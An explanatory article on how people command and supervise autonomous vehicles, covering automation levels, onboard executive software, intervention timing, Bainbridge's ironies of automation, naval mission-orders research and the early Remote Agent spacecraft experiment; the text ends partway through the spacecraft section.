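# Human command of autonomous vehicles: how operators supervise unmanned systems in and out of contact

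## How a person supervises a vehicle that drives itself

In supervisory control, a person sets a machine's goals and limits, monitors it, and intervenes when needed, while a computer runs it from moment to moment. Many unmanned vehicles now work this way. A survey submarine follows a route that its crew loaded before launch, a Mars rover steers around rocks that nobody on Earth has seen yet, and a driverless taxi brakes for a cyclist on its own. A person is still responsible for each of these machines, but may see very little of what it does and may have no contact with it for hours. Whether that person is in command depends on how the designers divided decisions between the person and the computer, and on how much time the person has to intervene.

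### From remote hands to supervision

In the older arrangement, called direct remote control or teleoperation, the operator moves a handle and a distant arm or vehicle copies the movement. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan traced its modern form, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, to mechanical linkages of around 1945 that let laboratory workers handle radioactive material from outside a sealed "hot cell". Electric and hydraulic drives and closed-circuit television then let the operator sit any distance away. The Navy and offshore oil companies attached such arms to submarines to replace divers as the work went deeper.

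Distance delays the picture an operator steers by. An operator who keeps steering anyway overshoots, then corrects an error that has already changed. The safe method is to move a little, stop, and wait to see what happened, which is painfully slow. Sheridan recounts that laboratory experiments had exposed the problem by 1965, and that the Surveyor lunar craft showed it on a real mission. Operators of submersibles without a cable had similar trouble because they might get only slow-scan video or sonar. William Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* proposed overlaying the last picture with a "predictor", an estimate of how the vehicle has moved since. In simulation experiments, the predictor gave operators good control in conditions where control was otherwise practically impossible.

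Supervisory control takes steering away from the person altogether, rather than helping them steer as a predictor does. Sheridan and Ferrell argued in 1967 that it offered a way around the delay, and Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, developed the idea for undersea vehicles, especially their arms and sensors. Sheridan and Verplank did not think a fully autonomous undersea robot was possible at the time. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), supervisory control and a scale of partial automation were the two ways to get some of the benefit of full autonomy anyway.

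To remove a nut from a bolt with a remote arm under direct control, the operator must make every half-turn by hand, through the communication delay. Under supervisory control, the operator instructs the computer at the arm to grip the nut, turn it halfway and pull, to let go and turn again if the pull meets resistance, and to stop and hand back control once the nut is free. The computer handles the quick feedback at the arm, where there is no delay. Sheridan compared this arrangement to a human supervisor working with a subordinate. The operator sends goals, constraints, plans and contingencies, and receives reports of progress and difficulties. Sheridan also noted that supervisory control helps even on a perfect link when the arm must react faster than a distant person can, for instance to avoid dropping something.

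### Ten levels, and what one number hides

The ten-level scale of partial automation became much more famous than the rest of the 1978 report. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book, presents the scale as an answer to the common view at the time that a system was either automated or not. At level 1 the person does everything without help from the computer. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

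Part of the trouble with the list is that it is easy to remember. The version most people know is condensed. According to Johnson and colleagues, the original table was three pages long and set the human's functions beside the computer's, with arrows showing how each depended on the other: who asks for options, who finds them, who selects, who approves, who starts the action, and who tells whom afterwards. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later writers dropped the human column and applied the numbers to whole machines.

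A single vehicle can operate at several levels of autonomy at once. In the same minute, a drone might hold its altitude without human input, propose a new route and wait for approval, and keep its camera pointed wherever the operator directs it. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, objected to the levels for this reason. A mission consists of many functions, often several at once, that change as it goes on, and each can be divided differently between person and computer.

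Even for one step, software at a low level of automation can have a lot of power. At level 3, the computer only narrows the options to a few. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power if the operator has no other way of learning what the options were. The operator makes the choice, but the software has determined what there is to choose from. The researchers also distinguish between being able to do a job without help and being free to decide what job to do, both of which are called "autonomy". A machine may be able to do a whole task by itself but start only when somebody asks it to.

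Level numbers also aren't comparable across scales. On the scale in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), a Level 5 spacecraft develops its own mission parameters and plans and makes reports available on request, and operators on the ground check on it occasionally. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a level 5 machine can't act until a person agrees.

Despite these limitations, the levels work well as a vocabulary for describing one function at one moment. Sheridan never meant them as design instructions and later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken them. The spacecraft scale is most useful where it specifies what the software may do without the operator. At its Level 2, the onboard software can find a fault and plan a remedy, but the operator must initiate any action beyond the small set that Level 1 allows. This rule makes it clear to an engineer who decides, and it would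 be just as clear without a level number.

### The onboard executive

On a modern vehicle, the subordinate in Sheridan's comparison is onboard software that engineers call the executive. It turns orders into actions, tracks their progress and decides what to do when something goes wrong. *Survey of Command Execution Systems for NASA Spacecraft and Robots* (Verma, Jónsson and colleagues, 2005) defines it as software that "realizes pre-planned actions". A planner works out those actions in advance, based on how it expects events to unfold. Events may differ from the plan, so the executive picks the next action in light of what has just happened. It also breaks large tasks into small ones, keeps simultaneous actions from clashing, shares out power and other resources, and diagnoses faults.

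Executives vary a great deal in how much of this they do. The simplest runs a list of commands, each at a fixed time or straight after the one before. Most spacecraft and rovers still worked this way when Verma and colleagues wrote. Such plans have to be cautious, allowing each activity as much time as it could need. One failure may also make the vehicle abandon the whole plan, even when parts of it could safely have continued. A more capable executive can test a condition before acting, or retry a step until it succeeds.

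*Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues, 2024) describes a small executive built for a simulated flight to an asteroid or similar body. The executive keeps a queue of tasks in order of priority. Recharging comes first, because a spacecraft without power is lost, followed by course corrections and then sending data to Earth. If the battery falls below a set threshold, the executive schedules a charging cycle and computes a new orientation that balances sunlight on the panels against keeping the target in view. It does not need approval from the ground to do this. A controller waiting for data might therefore receive none, even though nothing is broken, because the craft is carrying out a higher-priority task.

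The researchers ranked the spacecraft's tasks by hand. Long before the battery ran low, they had decided that power would take priority over communication, so the executive was applying their decision, not overruling the ground. Much of what looks like a machine's judgment during a mission is the application of a rule that people wrote in advance. The difficult cases are those in which a rule takes effect in a situation its writers did not foresee.

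### Command and control

The military phrase "command and control" joins two activities that are separate when a vehicle drives itself. Command means setting the vehicle's purpose and limits and bearing responsibility for the result, while control means directing how the vehicle carries out the task. For example, a person commands a vehicle by ordering it to map a harbour, keep 200 metres from any ship and return by dawn, and controls it by nudging it left around a buoy.

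*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) summarises Sheridan's five roles of a supervisor: planning the course of action, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Planning and instructing are mostly command, while monitoring and intervening are mostly control and need a working link. An operator who loses contact can therefore command the vehicle only through orders given beforehand. Chen and colleagues add that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instruction were.

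*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2021) describes two groups on the ground, neither of which steers the spacecraft. One has to convey its scientific and engineering intent to the onboard software and work out what the spacecraft is likely to do in response. The other has to reconstruct afterwards which decisions the software made and why.

The Defense Science Board thought that planning software could help people specify, before a mission, how much authority they delegate and what bounds they put on the vehicle's actions. It also insisted that people supervise every autonomous machine to some degree, and that there are no fully autonomous vehicles, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. The comparison is fair in that a soldier out of radio contact still acts under orders. But a soldier can also work out what the commander would have wanted in a case the orders did not cover,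 while the vehicle's executive software has only the goals, limits and models that people gave it. If a commander orders a vehicle only to "survey the bay", the software has to settle how close it may pass to a fishing fleet, and the commander may not realize that the order left this undecided.

Command authority is the right to decide what the vehicle does, and it determines whose decision prevails when the operator and the executive disagree. An operator can have this authority formally but lack it in practice. The phrase "meaningful human control", from the debate over autonomous weapons, is partly an attempt to name that gap.

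### Approving, vetoing and being out of reach

An operator's hold on a particular action can take three forms, and what separates them is the effect of silence.

When the operator must approve an action, the vehicle doesn't take it without a reply. If the executive proposes a new route and nobody answers, the vehicle stays on the old one or waits. This guards against rash action, but the vehicle can't change its plan while the operator is busy or the link is down. When the operator can only veto, the action goes ahead unless the operator objects. The vehicle copes better with an absent operator this way, but the software can't distinguish an operator who agrees from one who is distracted.

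When the operator cannot reach the vehicle, silence does not show whether the operator approves of an action, and the executive acts on the orders it already has. A dropped link can unintentionally remove the operator's veto, because the countdown still runs out and the action starts as if the operator had consented, even though the warning never arrived. Designers who want to keep the protection have to add a rule such as "take this action only if the operator has confirmed receipt of the warning".

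Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe how a person and a computer divide a decision, including approval and veto. They presuppose a connection between the two, so they don't cover whether the operator can reach the vehicle. Johnson and colleagues noticed a related gap in the original table, which lists no stop function. Yet one kind of machine in the table informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", which implies that the human is watching the computer work and has some way to stop it.

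### The time test

A right to intervene is worth something only if there is time to use it. The operator has to hear of the problem, notice it, understand it and do something, and the order has to get back to the vehicle. Intervention works only if

link delay + noticing + understanding + acting < time until the harm.

The link delay includes transmission in both directions, because the operator must receive the vehicle's report before sending an order. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any particular system.

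| Vehicle | Link, both ways | Noticing | Understanding | Acting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car with a remote supervisor | 0.3 s | 1 s | 2 s | 1 s | 4.3 s |
| Submerged vehicle 4.5 km away, on an acoustic link | 6 s | 60 s | 120 s | 30 s | 3 min 36 s |
| Mars rover, 12 light-minutes away | 24 min | 2 h | 3 h | 2 h | 7 h 24 min |

A remote supervisor may have time to prevent one harm but not another with the same vehicle. If a pedestrian steps out two seconds ahead of the car, the supervisor responds more than two seconds too late. Moving the supervisor into the driver's seat would remove the link delay and save 0.3 seconds, but the response would still be too late. Most of the delay is the time the person takes to respond. If the same car has stopped across a junction and an ambulance is five minutes away, the remote supervisor has ample time to act.

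Within acoustic range, the operator of a submerged vehicle can respond to a battery fault that leaves two hours of power, but not to a rock face 20 seconds ahead. If the vehicle is out of range and surfaces to report every six hours, the communication delay may grow to six hours, which is too long to deal with the battery fault. The rover's team cannot stop a wheel from slipping over a ledge in the next 30 seconds, but they can deal with dust that will block light from the solar panels over three weeks. With that much time, the signal delay hardly matters.

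The same calculation shows whether a remote supervisor has time to use a veto. If the car in the table gave its supervisor three seconds to object, an operator who needed 4.3 seconds would object too late.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge proposed much the same test for factories and power plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An operator can shut down a process by hand if there are several minutes to work out what is happening. A failure that unfolds within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For failures that unfold at speeds between these two, well-practised emergency actions can "buy time". A vehicle can also gain time by slowing down or keeping its distance, and a car can usually stop. An aircraft cannot simply stop, and Bainbridge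 used aircraft as an example of a process that must be stabilised instead.

Bainbridge also gave a reason to distrust small figures in the "understanding" column. Plant operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once, without that preparation, has minimal information to go on.

### How supervision goes wrong

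Several kinds of failure lengthen the operator's side of the sum, or stop the operator from acting at all.

An automation surprise happens when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. For example, an operator might tell a drone to climb, but it turns for home because a fuel rule has triggered. The drone may be working as its designers intended, but the operator still has to spend time finding out why it turned, and may try to override it in the meantime.

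A mode error occurs when an operator gives a command that would be right in one operating mode while the system is in another. For example, a control stick might tilt the camera in one mode and fly the aircraft in the other. If an operator pushes the stick forward to look down while it is in the flight mode, the aircraft dives. A mode error is an action by the operator, and it often leads to an automation surprise, which is a gap between what the operator expects and what happens.

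Overreliance means trusting automation beyond its reliability. An operator who overrelies on automation may miss faults, which researchers call complacency, or look at a problem and still accept the system's wrong advice, which they call automation bias. A complacent operator may never notice the problem, so the response time has no upper limit.

Loss of awareness is less dramatic and probably contributes to all of these. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer for air defence, uses the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness as perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what it will do next. Someone steering by hand does all this as part of the work, but a supervisor has to do it deliberately, with little to do in between. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*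 reports a set of simulation trials with thirty participants. The results suggested that operators recovered less well from automation failures when they had been removed from carrying out the task.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argued that the design of the job produces these failures, rather than lapses of attention that better operators would avoid. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little support for doing them. In practice, the operator must watch the automation and take over when it fails.

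Taking over needs skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator changes a setting in a few smooth moves, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. After months of watching a screen, the expert may have become a novice again. Such an operator can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last adjustment. And since a takeover happens when something has already gone wrong, it calls for more skill than ordinary running. Knowledge also fades without use, because people recall well what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by operating it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

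Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace this constant watching, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Supervising the computer's decisions is harder still. If engineers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

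Good automation can also hide faults. A controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault holds the readings steady until it can no longer compensate, and the operator first sees the fault when it is beyond control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. Spacecraft teams have since faced the same problem, and *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* includes among the ground crew's tasks finding anomalies that the onboard software's own decisions may have hidden.

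Bainbridge mostly recommended practice, such as a period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that isn't possible, time on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so training has to teach general strategies. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

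Bainbridge's argument about process plants applies most strongly to vehicles that a person watches live and must rescue within seconds or minutes. It applies less to a rover team, whose members plan and diagnose all day and so get constant practice at the tasks that matter. Where stopping is simple and inexpensive, Bainbridge suggested letting the system shut itself down, which is an option for a vehicle that can safely stop or surface. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) disputes the premise that human variability is a liability for engineers to remove, and argues that training, procedures and automation would seldom work without that variability. This fits Bainbridge's account, in which people fill the gaps that designers left, but operators still have just as little time to fill them.

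### Four questions for any vehicle

A level number does not show who commands a particular vehicle. The answers to four questions come closer.

1. Who sets the goal? This includes who sets the limits, and whether the vehicle may change either of them once it is under way.
2. Who may act without asking? The answer can differ between steering, replanning, dealing with a fault and using a weapon.
3. Who prevails when person and machine disagree? An override is an operator action that cancels, replaces or disables something the onboard executive is doing. Some vehicles accept an override at any time, some only in certain modes, and an override that fails the time test settles nothing.
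4. What happens when there is no contact? A lost link is a break in the radio or data connection between operator and vehicle. The fallback is what the vehicle is designed to do when it loses contact or cannot continue its task: stop, surface, circle, go home or carry on. Somebody chose that behaviour in advance, perhaps years before the link failed and without knowing where the vehicle would be.

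## Undersea vehicles: orders written for a machine out of contact

A submerged vehicle loses radio contact almost as soon as it dives. Seawater conducts electricity and so absorbs radio waves. The strength of a wave falls to about 37% of its starting value over a distance called the skin depth, which in seawater is roughly

skin depth (metres) = 250 / √frequency (hertz).

In seawater, a radio wave at one megahertz, in the AM broadcast band, fades to about 37% of its strength every 25 centimetres, so nothing usable gets through ten metres of water. At 10 kilohertz the same drop takes 2.5 metres, and about 2% of the wave's strength remains at ten metres. Navies use frequencies this low to send short messages to submarines from enormous antennas on land. An unmanned vehicle can't carry a transmitter that size, so it might receive an order this way but couldn't answer.

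Sound carries for kilometres under water, but it travels at only about 1,500 metres per second, and an acoustic modem sends very little data. At 1,000 bits per second, a plausible rate over a few kilometres, a one-megabyte sonar image takes more than two hours to send. Echoes from the surface and the seabed garble the signal, and layers of warmer and colder water bend it away from the receiver. Anyone listening nearby can hear it, so a military vehicle may keep quiet even when it is in range. The US Navy officer Tim McGeehan, in *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1*, lists deliberate silence among the reasons a commander may get little or no feedback from an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle has to surface to use ordinary radio or take a satellite position fix, and a ship can then see it or run into it.

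An undersea vehicle runs on orders written beforehand for most of a dive. An operator who hears nothing can't tell whether the vehicle is out of range, keeping quiet or lost. A Mars rover team waits longer for each signal but usually knows when it will come.

### Levels modelled on a submarine's crew

Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Curtis Blais and Robert McGhee designed a way of writing such orders at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. They say on the school's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* web page that people can supervise autonomous systems ethically "without constant communications". They use "ethical" mostly to mean that the vehicle stays within legal and safety limits that a responsible person has written into its orders.

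The vehicle's software has three levels, modelled on the crew of a manned submarine. The execution level controls the rudders, thrusters and sensors through constant feedback, as junior crew members do. The tactical level, like the watch officers, carries out whole behaviours, such as travelling to a point or searching an area. The strategic level acts as the commanding officer and decides which goal comes next. It starts one behaviour, then waits for the tactical level to report how it ended. The strategic and tactical levels make up the onboard executive.

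The strategic level can only follow a list of goals and branches that people wrote, so it has much less discretion than a human commanding officer. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a later report from the project, describes a more ambitious design that the school tried in the 1990s. A six-foot vehicle called Phoenix carried a separate computer that reasoned about its mission from rules. Phoenix worked well at sea, but the researchers realized that nobody could prove, in general, that such reasoning would carry out a given mission correctly. For its successor, Aries, they used fixed branches and checked every possible outcome. Such a check is much harder for planners that write their own task sequence, like those on some spacecraft.

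### What an order contains

The Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL) is a structured format for orders that a person can read and software can translate for many kinds of robot. An AVCL goal specifies the result and leaves the method to the tactical level. In one example, the vehicle must search a rectangle 500 metres by 3,000 metres for several targets, with an 80% probability of detection. The order contains no route, so the tactical level plans the search pattern.

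Even for a short order, the written description and the code can disagree. The researchers' draft description of this one gave the search depth as 25 to 50 metres, while the code had 25 to 75. Both ranges are valid, so a format check would not catch the mismatch. A commander who approved the description could have sent the vehicle 25 metres deeper than intended.

A Mission Execution Automaton is the formal machine that runs the orders. It has a finite set of goals, a starting goal, some end points, and a rule that picks the next goal from the current one and its outcome:

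next goal = δ(current goal, outcome).

The researchers derived the automaton from the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads symbols from a tape and changes state accordingly. Their version replaces the tape with an outside agent, which can be a robot, a simulation or a person at a keyboard. The automaton sends the agent a task and gets an outcome back. A planner can therefore rehearse a mission before launch by playing the part of the vehicle, typing in outcomes and watching which goal comes next. In one demonstration, the program that did this took 14 lines of code, and the mission orders took another 28.

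### One mission, branch by branch

The researchers' standard example is a mission with five goals. In an early version, each goal could end only in success or failure.

| Goal | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Take an environmental sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Meet a second vehicle in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
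| 5. Go to the recovery position | Mission complete | Abort |

If every step succeeds, the vehicle searches Area A, takes its sample, searches Area B, meets its partner and goes to the recovery position. If it searches Area A but can't get the sample, it goes straight to the recovery position. A simulated run that took this failure branch ended with the message "Mission Complete!", although the vehicle had no sample, had skipped Area B and never met its partner. The software had followed its orders exactly, but the commander might not have wanted the second vehicle to wait in Area C for a partner that had gone to the recovery position. A rehearsal gives the commander a chance to notice this.

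The third outcome, a constraint violation, means the vehicle is about to break a limit that its orders place on the goal. The example has six such limits. Throughout the mission, the vehicle must keep its navigation accurate, have all its safety equipment working and be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres. It must stay 1,000 metres from any vessel it detects. Until it heads for recovery, it must stay either 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep. All its mission equipment must work during the two searches and the sampling.

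Suppose the sampling gear breaks while the vehicle is searching Area A. With only two outcomes, the software would have to count this as a failed search and send the vehicle to start on Area B with the same broken gear. The third outcome lets the vehicle go directly to the meeting in Area C, which doesn't require the gear.

If a limit on navigation drift covers the whole mission, exceeding it causes a constraint violation in the search of Area A, the meeting and the trip to the recovery position. The vehicle may not return unless it can first correct its position estimate. One of the researchers' rehearsals followed this sequence and ended in an abort. The example doesn't specify whether an aborted vehicle then surfaces, settles on the bottom or drifts.

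A planner can find cases like these because the mission has so few possible histories. With two outcomes per goal, the mission in the table has 18. With three, it can't have more than 3⁵, or 243, since there are five goals and the vehicle never returns to an earlier one. The researchers banned loops at the strategic level for this reason, along with goals the vehicle could never reach and dead ends it could never leave.

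### What planners can check before launch

For a person to take responsibility for a mission, the researchers set three requirements.

*Semantic correctness* means that the operator fully understands the mission and can be sure it will move from task to task as intended in all foreseeable circumstances. *Consistent clarity* means that the vehicle runs the same mission that the operator approved, with no step in between that could change its meaning. This requirement should prevent errors like the mismatch in search depth. *Executable composition* means that the mission uses only behaviours that people have reason to trust on that vehicle, and that the vehicle can detect when a task has become impossible or a limit is near.

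A Mission Execution Ontology helps planners check these conditions. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations allowed between them, which software can search for contradictions. This one requires a mission to have exactly one starting goal, and each goal to have at most one successor for each outcome. Planners can also use it to find goals that nothing leads to. It also requires the vehicle to have the features each goal needs and to be able to detect when it is about to break any limit.

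Some of these checks were hard to write in the ontology language. It had no general way to express the ban on loops, so ordinary software had to enforce the ban. The language also made it difficult to state that a vehicle may take on a mission only if it can detect every relevant limit. The researchers could easily write the reverse, that a vehicle assigned to the mission can detect every limit, but software given that rule would infer that any assigned vehicle could detect the limits instead of checking whether it could.

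Even a perfect ontology would rely on what people had entered. If a planner records that the vehicle's sonar can detect a ship at 5,000 metres, the software will accept the mission because it cannot determine that the sonar has a range of only 2,000 metres in rough water.

### How much to leave to the subordinate

The human-factors researcher Christopher Miller, who developed some of these ideas with the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, approached the same problem as one of delegation. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller writes that giving a subordinate a task defines a "window of control authority" within which the subordinate may act. A wider window saves the supervisor more work, but the supervisor can narrow it or require the subordinate to check in before particular actions.

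Miller distinguished five ways to delegate: set a goal, prescribe a plan, forbid certain actions or states, require certain actions or states, or give a policy that ranks outcomes by value. The supervisor can combine these methods, each of which places a different obligation on the subordinate. For example, a subordinate given a goal must achieve it by any available means or report that it can't, whereas one given a plan must follow it whatever the result.

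Miller's prototype borrows the idea of a sports team's playbook, in which one short call stands for a plan that everyone already knows. An operator directing a group of unmanned combat aircraft picks a play such as "Airfield Denial", then supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The planning software fills in the rest, or reports that it can't, for instance because the aircraft don't have enough fuel to reach the target. The operator can create a workable plan with as few as five selections, or specify the play in more detail. The prototype let operators specify plans and required states, but not yet prohibitions, which make up most of the Monterey group's constraints.

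In the Monterey design, the vehicle may choose how to pursue a goal, such as searching Area A, but not which goal to pursue next. If its orders send it home, it can't decide to meet its partner instead. Miller's fifth method, policy, would let it make that choice. Miller intended policies partly for supervisors who, like anyone sending out a submarine, must give orders well in advance for circumstances they largely can't anticipate. Suppose the commander gives three points for meeting the second vehicle and takes away ten for entering a shipping lane. After a failed sample, going home scores 0, taking a short cut across the lane to the meeting scores −7, and taking a longer route that avoids the lane scores 3. The software would choose the longer route to the meeting, although nobody had written a branch for it.

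A vehicle that maximises a score is less predictable. A commander can read all 18 histories of the example mission, but can't list in advance everything that such a vehicle might do. Miller built the policy method to share out radio capacity on a battlefield, where a poor choice delays a message. A submerged vehicle that chooses a poor course under such a policy may do more damage before anyone hears of it.

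### Can a commander answer for it?

The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* states the project's guiding precept, that commanders who have validated well-structured orders can be confident that a distant system will do what they tell it and won't do what they forbid. The researchers base this on naval practice, in which commanders have long answered for ships they could not contact. Before the telegraph cable reached the US Asiatic Squadron, its officers made their own decisions. McGeehan quotes one of them, Caspar Goodrich, complaining that with the cable an officer became "a damned errand boy at the end of a telegraph wire".

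The precedent supports part of the claim. Commanders remained responsible for captains out of contact, but those captains, unlike the vehicle's software, could use their own judgement when their orders did not cover a situation. Brutzman and colleagues call their arrangement mission command, in which a commander states purpose and limits and leaves the method to subordinates. But orders that specify what to do at every branch leave much less initiative than mission command normally allows.

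The largest gap in the precept is that checking the mission graph can't show whether the reports the vehicle acts on are true. The check proves that the vehicle goes to Area B if the tactical level reports a failed search, but not that the search really failed. If a vehicle had to make five such reports on a mission and each had an independent 95% chance of being right, all five would be right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Even a correct report can mislead, since a search with an 80% probability of detection has a one-in-five chance of missing a target that is there. The researchers accept that nobody can test a search behaviour on every possible stretch of seabed. They instead give the graph a branch for every failure and set a time limit, so that a search that never ends counts as a failure. This handles a behaviour that gets stuck, but not one that finishes on time and reports the wrong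 result.

Brutzman and colleagues have two further replies. The first is to qualify vehicles much as navies qualify sailors, by testing each behaviour and then the whole mission. They propose four levels, from rescue work close to the ship up to the use of lethal force against an enemy who practises deception. The second is to have a person confirm an identification before the vehicle uses lethal force. In one of their scenarios, an adversary makes a hospital ship give off the electronic signals of a warship. A vehicle that reacts directly to its sensors attacks the hospital ship, which would be a war crime, but one that must first classify the contact and get a person's confirmation holds its fire, reports the threat and looks for the real attacker. The scenario shows how an enemy could make it difficult to tell friend from foe at sea, although the project argues on its web page that this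 is much simpler there than on land.

Confirmation needs a link, so a vehicle that must wait for a live answer can't fire while it is out of contact. But Brutzman and colleagues also allow people to authorise and confirm the critical steps in advance, with the permission stored in the vehicle's memory. In that case no person has looked at the particular ship, so the hospital ship is protected only if the vehicle classifies it correctly, and confirmation was supposed to check that classification.

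Orders also go out of date. A commander may tell a vehicle to guard a channel until Thursday, and the two sides may agree a ceasefire on Tuesday. Brutzman and colleagues would put time limits on delegated permissions, which restricts how long an outdated one can stay in force. Suppose a permission lasts 24 hours, and the vehicle surfaces every six hours to renew it. A commander who cancels the permission just after one contact must wait six hours for the next. If later contacts also fail, the permission lasts for up to 24 hours. A shorter period reduces this risk but makes the vehicle surface more often or give up its task sooner.

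The 2020 report also covers digital signatures, which would show who issued an order, and a shared ledger of messages, which would reveal gaps. The researchers worry that an enemy could capture a vehicle, use it to attack a neutral ship and blame a rogue commander. Complete records would help clear the commander afterwards but would not protect the ship.

How much of this a commander is responsible for depends on what the commander could foresee. The researchers make foresight a condition of liability, yet they also hold that whoever deploys a potentially lethal vehicle is liable for what it does, foreseen or not. These positions are consistent if a commander is liable for anything that a careful person in the same position would have foreseen. On that reading, the commander is clearly responsible for a bad branch in the orders, since a rehearsal would have exposed it, and for sending a vehicle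 into waters where its sonar was known to be poor. Responsibility for a false report from a well-tested sensor is less clear. The researchers would hold the manufacturer or programmer responsible for a flawed behaviour. Their method makes a commander's responsibility for the orders much clearer than responsibility for what the vehicle perceives.

The evidence so far comes mostly from simulation. Aries ran missions with success and failure branches in Monterey Bay, but neither it nor Phoenix carried the ethical constraints. By 2020 the group had demonstrated the three-way logic in a simulated man-overboard rescue with eight phases, and was calling the third outcome an "exception". It had also brought back loops, because a vehicle escorting a merchant ship through pirate waters has to repeat some steps. The researchers wanted every loop to have a limit, such as a maximum number of repeats,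 a deadline or a minimum level of power. They still listed software to automatically test every choice in every mission as future work.

### Override and silence

In this design, people set the goals and limits before launch, and the vehicle may not change them. It may make any decision within a goal without asking, and it may abandon a goal to avoid breaking a limit. Using lethal force requires a person's authorisation, either given live or stored in advance.

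Whether an operator can override the vehicle depends on distance. In the man-overboard scenario, the vehicle works close to the ship, and the operator can order it to stand off or take manual control. Brutzman and colleagues list a higher-priority instruction from a person as one of the conditions for interrupting the vehicle's logic. When the vehicle is out of contact, it follows its stored orders until the next contact, even if the commander now wants something else.

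In the design, a vehicle that loses its link carries on through its graph until it finishes, aborts or reaches a step that needs a person. For a rescue vehicle following a lifeboat beyond the horizon, the 2020 report calls for advance guidance on what to do by default if communications fail, and suggests that another ship could take over supervision partway through. The fallback is thus part of the mission, and planners can rehearse it like any other branch. How well it works depends on how well they planned it, as the vehicle forbidden to go home shows.

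### Larger vehicles and lasting payloads

Navies now give undersea vehicles far more consequential work than taking samples. In October 2026, Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) announced new payloads for two uncrewed underwater vehicles, Ghost Shark and Speartooth, some of them for an exercise in San Diego that week. Newdick's *Ghost Shark Extra-Large Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles' Payload Bay Seen For First Time* (2026) covers Ghost Shark, which will launch aerial drones, lay mines and carry out resupply missions on the seabed. Officials expect it to work alongside crewed submarines, according to CNA's *Australia's new 'Ghost Shark' submarines to carry aerial drones, sea mines* (2026).

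Public information about these vehicles mostly covers what they carry, with much less on how their crews write the orders or which actions need approval. The equipment gives a few hints about contact. *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes a video that shows a 12-tube launcher and two masts that the vehicle can raise. If either mast carries an antenna, the vehicle could communicate with its operators without fully surfacing. A crewed submarine nearby could supervise it by sound, but might give away its own position.

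The payloads also differ in how long an order's effects last. A commander may be able to recall an aerial drone by radio after launch, but a mine stays where the vehicle left it. A time limit on the permission to lay mines stops the vehicle from laying more but doesn't disarm those already on the seabed, so the commander has to decide before launch how long each mine should stay active.

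## Spacecraft: commanding by goals across a long signal delay

Most spacecraft follow timed lists of commands, called sequences. To write a sequence, a large team on Earth has to predict the craft's condition days in advance. In May 1999, NASA tried a different arrangement on Deep Space 1, a probe it had launched the previous October to test 12 new technologies. Controllers sent the probe goals, and onboard software called Remote Agent worked out the commands. The probe was about 60 million miles away (Garret, 2012, *The Remote Agent Experiment*), so a signal took more than five minutes each way.

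*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes a spacecraft with a very short list of goals. It had to spend an hour a day working out its orbit and run its ion engine for at most 12 hours. The team, from NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), gave Remote Agent control of the engine, the camera, navigation, the spacecraft's orientation and some power switches. Conventional flight software ran everything else and carried out Remote Agent's commands.

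### Three programs and a model of the spacecraft

Remote Agent consisted of a planner, an executive and a diagnosis program called Livingstone. All three worked from models that described how the spacecraft's parts behaved and what rules applied to them. Engineers wrote the models, and general-purpose search programs used them to find a course of action.

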